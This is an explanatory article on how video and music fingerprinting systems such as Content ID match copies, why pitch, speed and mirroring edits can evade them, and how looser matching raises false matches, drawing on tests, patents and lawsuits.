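# How Altered Copies Evade Video and Music Matching, and What More Tolerant Matching Costs

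## How matching systems recognise a copy, and the two errors they make

Content matching automatically compares uploaded videos, songs and pictures with a collection of known works. Platforms use it to find material that belongs to someone else, and safety teams use it to find terrorist or abusive recordings that have circulated before. Matching systems compare fingerprints, which are short codes or vectors that a program computes from a recording, rather than the files themselves. A platform's reference library is the set of stored fingerprints that it compares with every upload.

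The best-known system is YouTube's Content ID, which dates from October 2007. Qualifying copyright owners supply audio and video files, and YouTube scans each new upload against them (YouTube, *How Content ID works*). By November 2018, more than 9,000 partners had supplied over 80 million active reference files, according to Tubefilter (2018).

Someone can try to evade such a system by mirroring or cropping the picture, or by slightly changing a song's pitch or speed. A person still recognises the work at once. Whether the system detects the copy depends on how it computes the fingerprint and how close a match the platform requires. A platform that accepts looser matches will eventually accuse people who copied nothing.

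### One upload, step by step

Two Google patents describe complete designs for recognising a copy. Google filed *Three-dimensional wavelet based video fingerprinting* in May 2007, a few months before Content ID appeared. *Large-scale matching of audio and video* (Marwood, Keysers and colleagues, 2014) was filed in 2010. The patents show what engineers proposed, which may not match what YouTube runs today, but the steps are typical of the field.

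An ordinary checksum such as MD5 cannot recognise a recompressed copy of a film. The checksum changes completely if one bit of the file changes, and compressing the film with different settings changes bits throughout. So the matching system first decodes the upload into frames and discards detail. The 2007 design reduces the video to 15 frames a second, shrinks each frame to 64 by 64 pixels and removes the colour, so that a high-definition copy and a poor one look much alike.

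The system then samples the video by slicing it into overlapping segments. In the patent's example, each segment is 64 frames long and a new one starts every 16 frames. At 15 frames a second, each segment lasts a little over four seconds and a new one starts about every second. The segments overlap because a copy rarely starts at the same instant as the reference. This spacing ensures that some segment of the reference always starts within about half a second of any segment of the copy.

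The system then turns each segment into a fingerprint by replacing pixel values with sums and differences (a Haar wavelet transform). For example, if a row of four pixels has brightness 10, 8, 3 and 1, the neighbouring pairs have sums 18 and 4 and differences 2 and 2. The same operation on the two sums gives 22 and 14. The row becomes 22, 14, 2, 2, where 22 is the total brightness, 14 is the difference between the left and right halves, and the 2s are the differences within each half. The 2007 design applies this to every row, every column and every pixel position through time. It keeps only the largest results, records whether each is positive or negative, and sets everything else to zero. This leaves a rough map of the strong edges and movements. Compression mostly disturbs the small values, which the system has already discarded.

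The same arithmetic explains why a mirrored picture is hard to match. Reversing the row to 1, 3, 8, 10 gives 22, −14, −2, −2, so every difference changes sign. The patent encodes a positive value as 10 and a negative one as 01, so the new codes for those differences share no 1s with the original codes. In a whole frame, every difference that contrasts left with right changes sign, but purely vertical differences do not.

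Comparing a new fingerprint bit by bit with millions of others would take far too long, so the 2007 design computes a shorter signature. It shuffles the bits in a fixed order, notes the position of the first 1, and repeats this with many other fixed shuffles. For a random shuffle, the chance that two fingerprints have their first 1 in the same position equals their overlap, meaning the number of bits that are 1 in both divided by the number that are 1 in at least one. The system cuts the signature into blocks of four positions, looks up each block in a table and counts the hits for every reference. A block matches only if all four positions match, which happens about 66% of the time at an overlap of 0.9, about 6% at 0.5, and once in ten thousand at 0.1. Unrelated material therefore gets very few hits, but the system can also miss an altered copy, because an edit that lowers the overlap from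 0.9 to 0.5 removes about nine tenths of the copy's hits.

Audio matching follows the same stages but uses a different fingerprint, often one built from the peaks in a song's spectrum. Marwood and colleagues match sound and picture separately, so an upload's soundtrack can match one reference while its images match another.

A single hit is weak evidence of a copy, because two unrelated films can share a black screen or a stretch of blue sky. Temporal alignment checks whether the hits line up in time. If second 12 of the upload resembles second 312 of a reference, second 13 resembles second 313, and so on, every hit gives the same offset of 300 seconds. In the 2007 design, each pair of matching segments counts as a vote for an offset, for instance within a 15-second window, and the system picks the offset with the most votes. Votes from accidental resemblances are spread across different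 offsets. Marwood and colleagues ask for roughly 50 matching pieces of four bytes each and treat a match as stronger when the pieces share an offset. A quarter of a second of video yields about 100 bytes, so a flawless copy could reach 50 pieces within half a second, while a damaged one needs longer. A change of speed disrupts temporal alignment as well as the fingerprint. In a copy that runs 5% fast, the offset drifts by a second every twenty seconds, which spreads out the votes.

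In the last technical step, the system compares the similarity it has measured with the match threshold, above which it declares a copy. The rights holder has chosen in advance whether to monetise a matching video (run advertisements on it and usually keep the money), track its audience figures, or block it, and the choice can vary by country and by how much matched. YouTube's *Route claims for manual review* gives the example of an owner who monetises automatically when more than 50% of the asset matches and asks for a human check below that. YouTube itself holds back some claims, listed in its *Check the status of your claims* as "low confidence" and "short match", until the rights holder has reviewed them. A claim awaiting either kind of review lapses if nobody reviews it within 30 days. When a new reference arrives, Content ID also compares it with videos already on the site, starting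 with recent and popular ones, in what YouTube's *What is a claim?* calls a legacy scan.

### The threshold and the two errors

A matching system can make two kinds of error. It can fail to match a true copy, which is a missed copy, or it can match an upload to a reference that the upload does not copy, which is a false match. The system's sensitivity is the share of true copies, including altered ones, that it detects.

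Suppose the system scores every comparison from 0 to 100, and the scores follow two overlapping bell curves. Pairs of unrelated recordings average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, while altered copies compared with their originals average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the errors at four thresholds. The third column is for a better fingerprint that raises the average score of altered copies to 70 and leaves the scores of unrelated pairs unchanged.

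| Match threshold | Missed copies | Missed copies, better fingerprint | False-match rate per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 45 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 55 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |

In the table, every step that reduces false matches also increases missed copies. A platform using a given fingerprint can't avoid this trade-off and can only choose where to set the threshold. But the two errors change by very different amounts. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 45 catches about nine more altered copies in every hundred and multiplies the false matches by 290.

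A better fingerprint can reduce both errors at once. Switching from the old fingerprint at a threshold of 50 to the better one at 55 cuts missed copies from 15.9% to 6.7% and produces far fewer false matches. YouTube sought this kind of improvement in 2012, when it announced that a new video fingerprint caught cropped and mirrored copies. For some edits, a better fingerprint is the only remedy. If mirroring lowers a copy's score into the range of unrelated pairs, a threshold low enough to catch the copy would also match many unrelated pairs.

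Real scores don't fit bell curves exactly. The most likely problem is that more unrelated pairs score high than the curve predicts, because different films share stock footage, title cards and studio logos. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested fingerprints on photographs from a shop's catalogue and found that most of the false matches were between near-copies within the catalogue.

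### Why scale demands very low error rates

A false-match rate can be measured per comparison or per upload. The per-comparison rate is the probability that an upload wrongly matches one given reference, while the per-upload rate is the probability that it wrongly matches anything in the library. The two can differ by a factor of millions, so a reported rate cannot be interpreted without knowing which one it is.

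If the library holds N references and the average probability of a false match per comparison is p, each upload produces Np false matches on average, even if the comparisons are not independent. The chance that an upload has at least one false match is therefore at most Np, and Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that this bound doesn't require independence either. The chance can be well below Np when false matches cluster, for example when an upload with a common title card matches fifty references at once.

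If a system has ten million references and p = 10⁻⁹, or one false match in a billion comparisons, then Np = 10⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.01, or one false match for every hundred uploads. A hypothetical platform that receives a million uploads a day would produce about 10,000 false matches daily.

Whether this many false matches is tolerable depends on how common copying is. Suppose that one in a hundred of the platform's million daily uploads is an altered copy, and that the matcher uses the threshold of 50 in the table, where it finds 84% of them. It then catches about 8,400 of the 10,000 copies, but also makes 10,000 false matches. More than half of its matches are wrong, even though the error rate is one in a billion comparisons. At a threshold of 40, an error rate of only three in a hundred thousand would give each upload about 317 false matches, and the system would be worthless.

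The invented platform is also small compared with YouTube, which reported in April 2025 that it received more than 20 million videos a day on average. With that many uploads and the 80 million references of 2018, the same p would produce 1.6 million false matches a day, and reducing that to 10,000 would require a p of about 6 × 10⁻¹². These figures don't estimate YouTube's actual errors, since p is made up, but they give an idea of how low a matcher's false-match rate must be for it to be usable there.

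Systems keep false matches this rare mostly by requiring several agreements instead of one. If an accidental resemblance at a given offset has a probability of one in a thousand, three independent ones have a probability of one in a billion. But resemblances are not always independent, since consecutive seconds of a still picture are nearly identical. Requiring more agreements also makes short or damaged copies harder to match, so reducing false matches increases the number of missed copies.

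Rates this low are hard even to measure. Fojcik (2026), in *Efficient Logic Gate Networks for Video Copy Detection*, notes that detection needs well-calibrated scores because it depends on a threshold, whereas a search engine only has to rank results sensibly. Fojcik chooses the threshold that best balances precision and sensitivity on validation data. The collection used in the experiments holds 3,000 pairs of near-duplicates and 3,000 pairs of unrelated videos, which is enough for comparing methods. But a matcher that made no mistakes on 3,000 independent unrelated pairs could still have a false-match rate of about one in a thousand, which would mean 10,000 false matches per upload against ten million references.

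Kazempourradi and colleagues get much further by comparing 27,684 calibration queries, none of them a copy of anything registered, with 98,985 references. This gives about 2.7 billion comparisons, and the lowest false-match rate they report is 10⁻⁸ per comparison. At 10⁻⁹ they could expect only two or three false matches in the whole set, and their rule requires at least five to set a threshold. Their main target is 10⁻⁷, which for their library means about one false match per hundred unregistered images. For a library of ten million, the same target would mean an average of one false match per upload. A per-upload rate likewise holds only for the library on which it was measured. If the library doubles and everything else, including the threshold, stays the same, the expected number of false matches also doubles.

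### Three ways to tolerate an alteration

A fingerprint is invariant to an edit if it stays the same, or nearly the same, after that edit. A designer who wants matches to survive a particular edit can normalise the input to remove the alteration, as the image code of the ISCC standard does when it trims uniform borders from a picture before computing anything. Another method is to train on the alteration, as with SSCD, a neural network that learns its descriptors from heavily altered copies of the same images. The matcher can also try different versions of the upload. For example, a matcher using PDQ, Meta's picture hash, can try all eight flips and quarter-turns of the uploaded image.

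Normalising, training and searching each produce false matches in a different way. Normalising deletes information that might have told two works apart. Training can go too far. Kazempourradi and colleagues warn that general-purpose image networks may match different photographs of the same object, because they learn what a picture shows more than which picture it is. Searching eight variants requires eight times as many comparisons, so at an unchanged threshold the expected number of false matches can rise up to eightfold. That is far less than the 290-fold increase in the table for lowering the threshold by five points. Searching also adds tolerance only for the alterations the designer chooses, while a lower threshold loosens the standard for every upload.

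### The same recording, but a lawful use?

A matching system can recognise a recording without determining whether copyright law allows its use. Shenaz Zack, a product manager at YouTube, illustrated this in *Content ID and Fair Use*, a post from the system's early years. Zack describes two videos that contain the same minute of a pop song. In one, a baby dances to it, and in the other, a lecturer plays it in a class on copyright law. Content ID might treat the videos identically, though one may be fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses without the copyright holder's permission, and the other not.

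Rights holders can instead set rules based on the length of the matching clip or the share of the video it fills. For example, a label might block only videos that contain more than a minute of a song. These rules are a weak proxy for fair use, which American judges decide by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market. A match gives some information about the amount taken but almost none about the other three factors. Even the amount is not enough to judge the third factor, because a small sample can count against fair use if it is the heart of the work. In 2024 YouTube told uploaders that automated systems cannot decide fair use because only courts can.

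Matching also cannot establish ownership. YouTube can tell who uploaded a video first, according to its *Learn about the Copyright Match Tool*, but not who owns it or who has permission to post it. YouTube's rules for partners, *Content eligible for Content ID*, make rights holders responsible for avoiding both claims on misidentified content and claims that interfere with authorised uses.

A claim can be wrongful, meaning that the claimant has no right to make it, even when the match is correct. YouTube offers uploaders five reasons for disputing a claim. One is that the system misidentified the material. Three others, fair use, permission and the public domain, can all apply to a correct match. The fifth, that the content is the uploader's own, can apply either when the system confused two works or when somebody registered a reference that was not theirs to register. A stricter threshold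 would remove hardly any of the wrongful claims in the second case, because the matches are correct.

In *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a draft marked preliminary, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) upload music whose legal status they know, so that they can assess Content ID's matching separately from the claims it generates. They find that the matching is generally accurate but that the claims differ systematically from what the law entitles claimants to.

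## Tests of YouTube's music matching in 2009

In 2009, long before Arnórsson and colleagues tested Content ID, a YouTube user named Scott Smitelli tested it by uploading altered versions of a single pop song. According to his account, quoted in Coding Horror's *YouTube vs. Fair Use*, YouTube had taken down his parody of a car commercial because it contained an unlicensed song, and identified the video again every time he re-uploaded it. He then tried every manipulation of the sound he could think of, using what he called an "almost-scientific method".

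According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Smitelli uploaded 82 videos with altered versions of "I Know What Boys Like" by the Waitresses and noted which ones Content ID identified. Benedetto reported the results on the technology site Slashdot in April 2009, in *Analyzing YouTube's Audio Fingerprinter*. The results are now historical, and Smitelli warned about a year and a half later that some of his findings might have changed.

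### What Content ID caught and missed

Content ID generally found the song within minutes. Changing the volume made no difference, even by 48 decibels in either direction, which multiplies or divides the amplitude by about 250. The louder copy was too distorted to listen to, and the quieter one was inaudible. Content ID also matched copies with constant background noise until the noise passed 45% on Smitelli's scale.

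Changes to pitch and tempo could be much smaller and still evade Content ID. It caught all the subtle ones, but Smitelli found that it took "changes of up to 5%" before the system consistently failed. "Up to" suggests that the limit varied with the kind of edit and was 5% at most.

Some results were erratic. Content ID recognised the song when Smitelli recorded it with a camcorder from 5 feet and from 31 feet, but not from 12 feet. This could happen if the copies' scores were close to the match threshold, because small chance differences between recordings would then determine whether each one matched.

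Content ID missed the song when Smitelli muted its first 30 seconds, but detected it when he kept only those 30 seconds. He inferred that the reference library held only the opening of this song, and said he didn't know whether the same was true of others. Techdirt's *An Analysis Of YouTube's Content Fingerprinting System* took the result to mean that Content ID checked only the beginning of a video. A reader objected that YouTube had flagged a video with 20 seconds of "Hells Bells" at the end. That refutes Techdirt's explanation but not Smitelli's, because the reader didn't say which part of the song was used, and it could have been the opening.

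A gap like this may have nothing to do with how well a matcher tolerates distortion. In *Evaluating musical fingerprinting systems*, Porter (2013) found a similar gap in Chromaprint, an open-source program for identifying music files. Chromaprint recognised 99% of 30-second clips from the start of a recording and none of those that began 30 seconds in.

Content ID also missed copies in which the two stereo channels were out of phase. Smitelli concluded that the matcher mixed the channels into one before analysing them, which cancelled out the sounds common to both. The three open programs that Porter tested all convert recordings to mono in the same way.

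All these results depend on one song. If a 3% change of pitch hid 30% of all songs from Content ID, a test with one song would still have a 70% chance of showing a match, and the tester might conclude that Content ID tolerates a 3% change. The 5% figure therefore describes this song in 2009 and can't serve as a general limit. For comparison, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to assess Content ID for *Out of Tune?*.

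Smitelli's tests showed when Content ID missed a copy, but not how often it would wrongly match an unrelated upload, because every upload contained the song. The results therefore can't show whether Content ID tolerated alterations because its fingerprint was good or because its match threshold was low.

### How Shazam pairs peaks

YouTube did not publish how its music matcher worked. In the comments on Coding Horror's post, Smitelli wrote that a YouTube employee had told him the audio matching came from a company called Audible Magic and that Google had built the video matching itself. For a fuller explanation of audio matching, he referred readers to *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (Wang, 2003), which describes a competitor, Shazam, a service that names a song from a few seconds recorded on a phone. We can't determine from Shazam's method exactly why Content ID missed a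 given copy, but we can see why a small change of speed can disrupt matching more than loud noise does.

Shazam computes a spectrogram, a grid of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. It keeps only the peaks, which are points with more energy than everything around them, and discards how loud they are. It then chooses some peaks as anchors and pairs each anchor with several peaks in a nearby region of the grid. Each pair gives a hash, a short code that combines the two peaks' frequencies and the time between them. In Wang's example, each of these three numbers takes 10 bits, so a hash can have about a billion values, while a single frequency can have only 1,024. This makes accidental matches between hashes far rarer than between single frequencies.

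The program looks up each of the sample's hashes in the library. It then scores each song by the largest number of hits that share the same time offset between the song and the sample.

Wang sets the match threshold by collecting the scores that wrong songs receive, adjusting for the size of the library, and choosing an acceptable rate of false matches per query, such as 0.1% or 0.01%. A rate of 0.01% may suit someone identifying a song in a bar, but it would produce a hundred false matches a day on a platform with a million daily uploads.

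With this design, turning a song up or down has almost no effect on matching, because it moves none of the peaks. Noise hides some peaks and adds others, but the surviving peaks stay in place. If half the peaks survive, only about a quarter of the pairs do, since a pair needs both of its peaks. That is still more than enough, because Wang reports that a badly corrupted 15-second sample can match with only 1–2% of its hashes intact. In a test against 10,000 songs, the method recognised about half of the 15-second samples when pub noise was eight times as powerful as the music.

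### What pitch, tempo and speed do to a hash

A matcher reacts differently to changes in speed and tempo, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Sonnleitner and Widmer's *Robust Quad-Based Audio Fingerprinting* uses "speed" for changes that make a song both faster and higher, as when a turntable runs too fast. A tempo change alters only the timing, and a pitch shift alters only the frequencies. The table gives the effect of a 5% increase in each.

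| 5% increase in | A peak at 2,000 Hz | A gap of 1 second between peaks | Time alignment over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Moves to 2,100 Hz | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Tempo | Unchanged | Shrinks to 0.95 seconds | Drifts by 1.5 seconds |
| Speed | Moves to 2,100 Hz | Shrinks to 0.95 seconds | Drifts by 1.5 seconds |

The effect of the frequency change depends on the spectrogram's resolution. Sonnleitner and Widmer sample the sound 16,000 times a second and analyse 2,048 samples at a time, which gives frequency bins 16,000 / 2,048 = 7.8 Hz wide. Moving a peak from 2,000 to 2,100 Hz shifts it by about 13 bins, and even a 1% increase would shift it by two or three. Shazam's lookup requires identical hashes, so a shift of one bin is as bad as a shift of 13.

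Tempo changes do less harm to the hashes. Landmark, an open-source program based on Wang's method, records the gap between peaks in steps of 32 milliseconds. A 5% faster tempo shortens a ten-step gap by just under half a step, so many gaps of ten steps or fewer still round to the same number.

The 1.5-second drift also makes alignment harder, because in steps of 32 milliseconds it spreads the hits over about 47 offsets instead of concentrating them at one. Wang's method assumes that the sample and the reference run at the same speed. He mentions general line-fitting techniques that could find a match at another speed, but rejects them as slow and sensitive to stray points. A wide voting window, like the 15-second one in Google's 2007 video patent, would tolerate the drift but would also count more accidental hits together.

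### Measurements on open programs

Porter measured the combined effect with clips from 20,000 recordings. Landmark recognised 94% of unaltered 30-second clips. Halving the volume made hardly any difference, but a 1% increase in speed cut the figure to 7%, and increases of 2.5% and 5% cut it to zero. Chromaprint, which uses a different fingerprint, recognised 27% of clips when they were sped up by 1% and none when they were sped up by 5%.

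Landmark's bins are 21.5 Hz wide, which helps explain why it failed so quickly as the speed-up increased. A 1% speed-up moves every peak below about 1,075 Hz by less than half a bin, so some hashes survive. At 2.5%, only peaks below about 430 Hz move that little.

Six and Leman (2014), in *Panako*, tested an implementation of Wang's method by the same programmer, Dan Ellis, but applied the three edits separately. It handled tempo changes surprisingly well, but failed when the pitch changed by more than about 3% and couldn't handle speed changes. Sonnleitner and Widmer describe a similar contrast in a matcher that computes wavelets from the spectrogram, which tolerated tempo changes of 10% in either direction but was sensitive to speed changes of only 2%. In both cases, the change in frequency seems to be the main cause of failure.

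Content ID in 2009 therefore seems to have tolerated larger changes than plain peak hashing would. Smitelli found a limit near 5%, higher than the 3% at which Ellis's program failed on pitch. The comparison is loose, because Smitelli used one song and gave a single limit for pitch and tempo. A different design could explain the difference. Wang lists Audible Magic among Shazam's competitors and says it used another algorithm, called Muscle Fish.

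Widening Shazam's bins to get the same tolerance would cause many more accidental matches. For a 2,000 Hz peak to stay in its bin half the time after a 5% rise, the bins would have to be 200 Hz wide instead of 7.8, or about 26 times as wide. Each hash contains two frequencies, so accidental matches between hashes would become roughly 650 times as common if the frequencies were evenly spread. A later patent, *System and method for adding pitch shift resistance to an audio fingerprint*, instead describes computing several fingerprints of a track at different pitches.

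Six and Leman's own program, Panako, uses a fingerprint that changes less when the audio is altered. It builds each hash from three peaks on a frequency scale with the same number of bins in every octave. A pitch shift moves all three peaks by the same number of bins, so the number of bins between them stays the same. A tempo change scales the time gaps between the peaks by the same factor, so the ratio of the gaps also stays the same.

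In tests against about 30,000 songs, Panako made no false matches and still recognised more than a third of the clips after an 8% tempo change. Six and Leman chose some of the limits on its tolerance. They also store the rough position of two of the peaks in the hash, which makes it better at telling songs apart but restricts how far the pitch can move. They could have allowed larger tempo changes, but say this would have made the hash less distinctive.

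### Altered songs in lyric videos

Smitelli altered his song as a test. *Transpositions Within User-Posted YouTube Lyric Videos* (Plazak, 2016) examined how often ordinary uploads contained such changes. In 2011 Plazak collected ten unofficial lyric videos for each of ten hit songs and compared them with the official recordings. Of the 100 videos, 42 differed in pitch or tempo. The pitch was off by at least a semitone in 36 videos, and the tempo by at least three beats a minute in 22.

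Of the 36 videos, 32 were one semitone higher or lower than the original. A semitone up is an increase of 5.9%, just beyond the point at which Content ID had consistently failed in Smitelli's tests. A few uploaders also wrote that they had changed the sound to avoid copyright problems. This suggests that uploaders may have been aiming for Content ID's limit, but it doesn't prove it, because a semitone is also the natural unit for transposing music and Plazak didn't count smaller shifts. Plazak also didn't test whether the changes prevented a match.

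People alter recordings for many innocent reasons, so a change of speed doesn't prove that the uploader meant to evade matching. Someone may want to sing or play along in a comfortable key, or may prefer a slower version. Radio stations sometimes play songs slightly fast to fit a time slot, as Six and Leman point out, and DJs change pitch and tempo almost continuously. Archives can introduce the same changes by accident when they digitise old tapes and records at the wrong speed. Some of Plazak's uploaders may also have copied a video without knowing it had been altered.

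Plazak repeated the study in 2015 with mostly the same method and found alterations in 24 of 100 videos. If the videos were independent, chance would produce a drop that large less than 1% of the time. But they came in groups of ten per song, so they weren't fully independent, and the set of songs had also changed. Plazak suggests that more rights holders may have chosen to earn money from copies instead of blocking them, which would give uploaders less reason to disguise a song.

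Both surveys were also limited to videos still on the site. If Content ID had already blocked many unaltered copies, altered ones would make up a larger share of what remained. The 42% is therefore a poor estimate of how many uploaders altered their songs, and an even worse estimate of how often altering them worked.

### Were the visible edits superstition?

Uploaders also visibly altered copies of films and television programmes, mirroring the picture or covering it in digital snow. The critic Mike Rugnetta later argued in an interview with Lifehacker that most of this was superstition. He said people who believed they had beaten Content ID had "just uploaded content that Content ID wasn't looking for". The owner might never have registered the work with YouTube, or might have told YouTube to leave copies up.

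The belief had some basis, since Smitelli wrote that mirroring the picture had once defeated the video matcher and that the YouTube employee had acknowledged it. According to the employee, YouTube left the weakness in place because most users wouldn't go to the trouble and "nobody wanted to watch a video that had been flipped". In 2012 YouTube announced a fingerprint that caught mirrored copies, but uploaders could easily have gone on using the trick after it stopped working, because they had little reliable information. In *Copyright Gossip*, Kaye and Gray analysed 144 YouTube videos to study how creators understand copyright and try to reduce their risks on the platform.

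Rugnetta is right that an altered video's survival proves very little, and this applies to Plazak's lyric videos too. Smitelli's main results are stronger evidence. Content ID identified many versions of the same song, so the song was in the reference library, and the edits are probably why other versions went unmatched. The version with the muted opening is an exception because the reference itself may have been incomplete.

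Rugnetta overstates Content ID's abilities when he suggests it could recognise almost anything a person could. His evidence was a playlist of eight visibly altered anime uploads, five of which YouTube had blocked within two weeks. Content ID may have missed the other three, or the copyright owners may not have wanted them blocked. To find out which, Rugnetta would have needed to upload unaltered copies of the same episodes and see whether YouTube blocked those.

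## Sped-up songs, altered films and the countermeasures of Google and Audible Magic

In July 2025 the New York Times article *YouTube pirates are cashing in on Hollywood's summer blockbusters* (Grant and Mickle, 2025) described a far larger collection of suspect uploads than Rugnetta's eight anime episodes. Krzysztof Franaszek, the founder of Adalytics, a firm that analyses advertising campaigns for brands, had found 9,000 possible copyright violations on YouTube, with more than 250 million views in total. The uploads dated from July 2024 to May 2025 and included films from every major studio, films still in cinemas, Netflix exclusives, television series and live college football. More than 200,000 people watched one copy of Disney's "Lilo & Stitch" in the days after the film opened.

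A longer printing of the article, Oman Observer's *YouTube pirates cashing in on Hollywood's Blockbusters*, reported that some uploaders had mirrored or cropped the picture and others had added footage of ordinary people to the end of the film. AdExchanger's *Why Advertisers Can't Figure Out If They're Monetizing Illicit Content On YouTube* reported that the picture in the sports streams might zoom, blur or change colour every five minutes or so, apparently to disrupt matching. But many uploaders relied on timing, deleting a film on the day they posted it or swapping it for something innocuous within a couple of days. None of these accounts includes the number of altered copies among the 9,000.

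YouTube objected to the word "illicit". Its spokesperson, Jack Malon, said that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in 2024 and that rights holders had let about 90% of them stay up, so nobody could call a video illicit without checking what its owner had chosen. The objection is fair, but YouTube could have settled it. When Adalytics and the Times gave it 200 of the videos, most of them full-length films, it declined to say what share the owners had permitted.

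Malon also conceded that "mistakes do occur" and dismissed the research as a way to win customers for Adalytics. The firm does have a commercial interest. Adalytics' *Is YouTube billing* opens with questions about refunds to advertisers, the promotion of such videos to viewers and the deletion of details from advertisers' reports. The research was not designed to measure how well Content ID matches altered films.

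### Sped-up songs and the suit against Believe

On 4 November 2024 Universal Music Group (UMG) and two smaller companies sued the French music distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore in a federal court in New York. Distributors deliver recordings to services such as Spotify, TikTok and YouTube and collect royalties on them. UMG's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2024) demanded at least $500 million. It alleged that many of Believe's tracks were sped-up copies of hits, such as "Just Dance (sped up)" by "Llady gaga", and that such tracks are "more likely to evade the checks" that services run.

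Other parts of the complaint make evasion look less important. UMG alleged that Believe's tools identified many of the sped-up recordings, but that Believe took no effective steps to remove them. It also alleged that Content ID had flagged conflicts between Believe's tracks and UMG's recordings, and that Believe often gave up its claim on YouTube while still supplying the same track to other services. None of the five examples of this has "sped up" in its title, so they show little about speed in particular. But if the allegations are right, many of the copies stayed in circulation because Believe didn't act after matching tools had found them.

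Believe's tracks also reached the services through a bulk feed rather than as ordinary uploads, under contracts in which Believe purported to license them. A service may well treat a track from a licensed supplier differently from a stranger's upload. A title that includes "sped up" discloses the alteration and probably helps listeners who want that version find it.

UMG also alleged in its complaint that Believe wrongfully used Content ID to claim ownership of UMG's recordings and so diverted or delayed the royalties. A matcher that tolerates changes of speed could make this problem worse, because if somebody registers a sped-up copy as a reference, the matcher will also connect it with uploads of the original song.

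Believe told Music Business Worldwide, a trade publication, that it strongly refuted the claims. No court ruled on them. The parties asked in late December 2025 to pause the case for settlement talks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Ends Copyright Suit Against French Label Believe* (2026), and on 3 April 2026 they agreed to dismiss it permanently, without disclosing the terms. In the same week, TikTok's distribution service, SoundOn, announced that it would use ACRCloud's technology to catch manipulated audio before it reached streaming services, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Believe settle lawsuit that alleged 'industrial-scale' copyright infringement*.

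UMG has since brought a similar case against DistroKid, which says it delivers about 40% of the world's new music. In the suit, filed in Delaware on 15 September 2026, UMG lists 1,000 recordings and again complains of sped-up and slowed-down copies. On 4 December, DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Boles (2026) in *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*. The company called the charge of inadequate filtering "flat-out wrong" and said that, among tens of millions of recordings, UMG had pointed to only five cases in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that the streaming services had not flagged.

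Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*, reported that DistroKid was already removing tracks aggressively by October and that some artists said theirs were wrongly removed. Smith (2026), in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*, asked how many of the removed uploads were not AI music. These removals don't measure false matches, since a distributor can remove a track for many reasons other than a fingerprint. They do suggest that a lawsuit can push a distributor to remove too much, because it faces up to $150,000 in damages for each work.

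### Did the alterations protect these copies?

The best evidence on this question is a small test by an advertising buyer who had contributed to the Adalytics research. The buyer downloaded a pirated video from YouTube and uploaded the same file from another account. AdExchanger reported that Content ID immediately flagged the upload as Viacom's property, although the original had stayed up for days. Any alterations the pirate had made did not hide the file from Content ID on the day of the test.

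The buyer wondered whether Content ID's rules were less strict in some countries. Viacom might also have registered its reference only after the first upload, or Content ID might have matched both uploads but applied a different policy to each. We can't tell which explanation is right from one file, but the test does show that a copy can survive for reasons unrelated to its fingerprint.

Surviving copies can also give a misleading picture of which alterations work. Suppose pirates upload 1,000 films, 300 of them mirrored, and the platform blocks 90% of both the mirrored and the unmirrored films. Of the 100 survivors, 30 are mirrored. Someone who found those 30 might conclude that mirroring is a common way past the filter, though here it made no difference. To measure the effect of mirroring, a researcher would also need to know how many mirrored and unmirrored copies the platform blocked,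 which Adalytics could not see.

Altered copies of songs may be very common to begin with. Audible Magic, which reportedly supplied YouTube's early audio matching, writes that as much as 50% of the music it sees on user-upload platforms has a changed pitch or tempo. Pex, which also sells matching, put edited songs at about 38% of the music on TikTok, according to Jambands. Both companies benefit if customers believe the problem is large. But even if the share is much lower, any large sample would include altered songs, whether or not the alteration helps them stay online. Many listeners like them, and record labels now release official sped-up versions. Audible Magic credits sped-up versions, official and unofficial, with almost all the success of Lizzy McAlpine's "ceilings".

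Google acknowledges that altered copies sometimes get past Content ID. Its *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* gives two reasons why the system can miss a copy: the uploader tried to evade it, or the video used the work only briefly. Rights holders made about 3.7 million manual claims in the second half of 2023, compared with just over a billion automatic ones. Manual claims are mainly for copies that Content ID missed, so their number gives some idea of its failures. But it is a poor estimate of missed copies, because it includes brief excerpts and leaves out copies that nobody noticed.

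### Mixing several pitches into one fingerprint

According to the same report, Content ID has to keep adapting to flipped, framed, recoloured and pitch-shifted copies without starting to match works that are merely similar. Two Google patents propose ways to do this, but they don't prove that Google uses either method. In 2012 YouTube announced an improvement for cropped and mirrored videos, which is better evidence of a change in the live system, but the announcement didn't explain how the improvement worked.

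*System and method for adding pitch shift resistance to an audio fingerprint* starts from a matcher designed to recognise exact recordings. According to the patent, even an ordinary audio format can shift the pitch slightly, and the matcher may then miss the copy. The patent's method combines fingerprints of each song at several pitches into one fingerprint of the original size. Storing them separately would take a great deal of storage and slow down the search when there are millions or billions of references.

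The program might make three versions of a song at the original tempo, one 3% lower in pitch, one unchanged and one 3% higher. It then computes a fingerprint for each version. If a short stretch of sound gives a 100-byte code, the program has three candidate bytes for each of the 100 positions. It turns each candidate into a random-looking number, always the same number for the same byte, and at each position keeps the candidate with the highest number. The final 100-byte code has about a third of its bytes from each version.

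The choice has to be repeatable. If the program picked bytes at random, two fingerprints of the same song would differ. With a fixed rule, two programs that have the same three candidates always choose the same one.

The table gives a simplified calculation of the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. It shows the share of bytes on which a copy agrees with its reference, ignoring coincidences. The calculation assumes that a 3% change of pitch alters every byte of an ordinary fingerprint, and that otherwise identical sounds give identical bytes. The patent allows a matcher to compare an upload with a combined reference. The last column assumes that the matcher combines three pitches of the upload as well.

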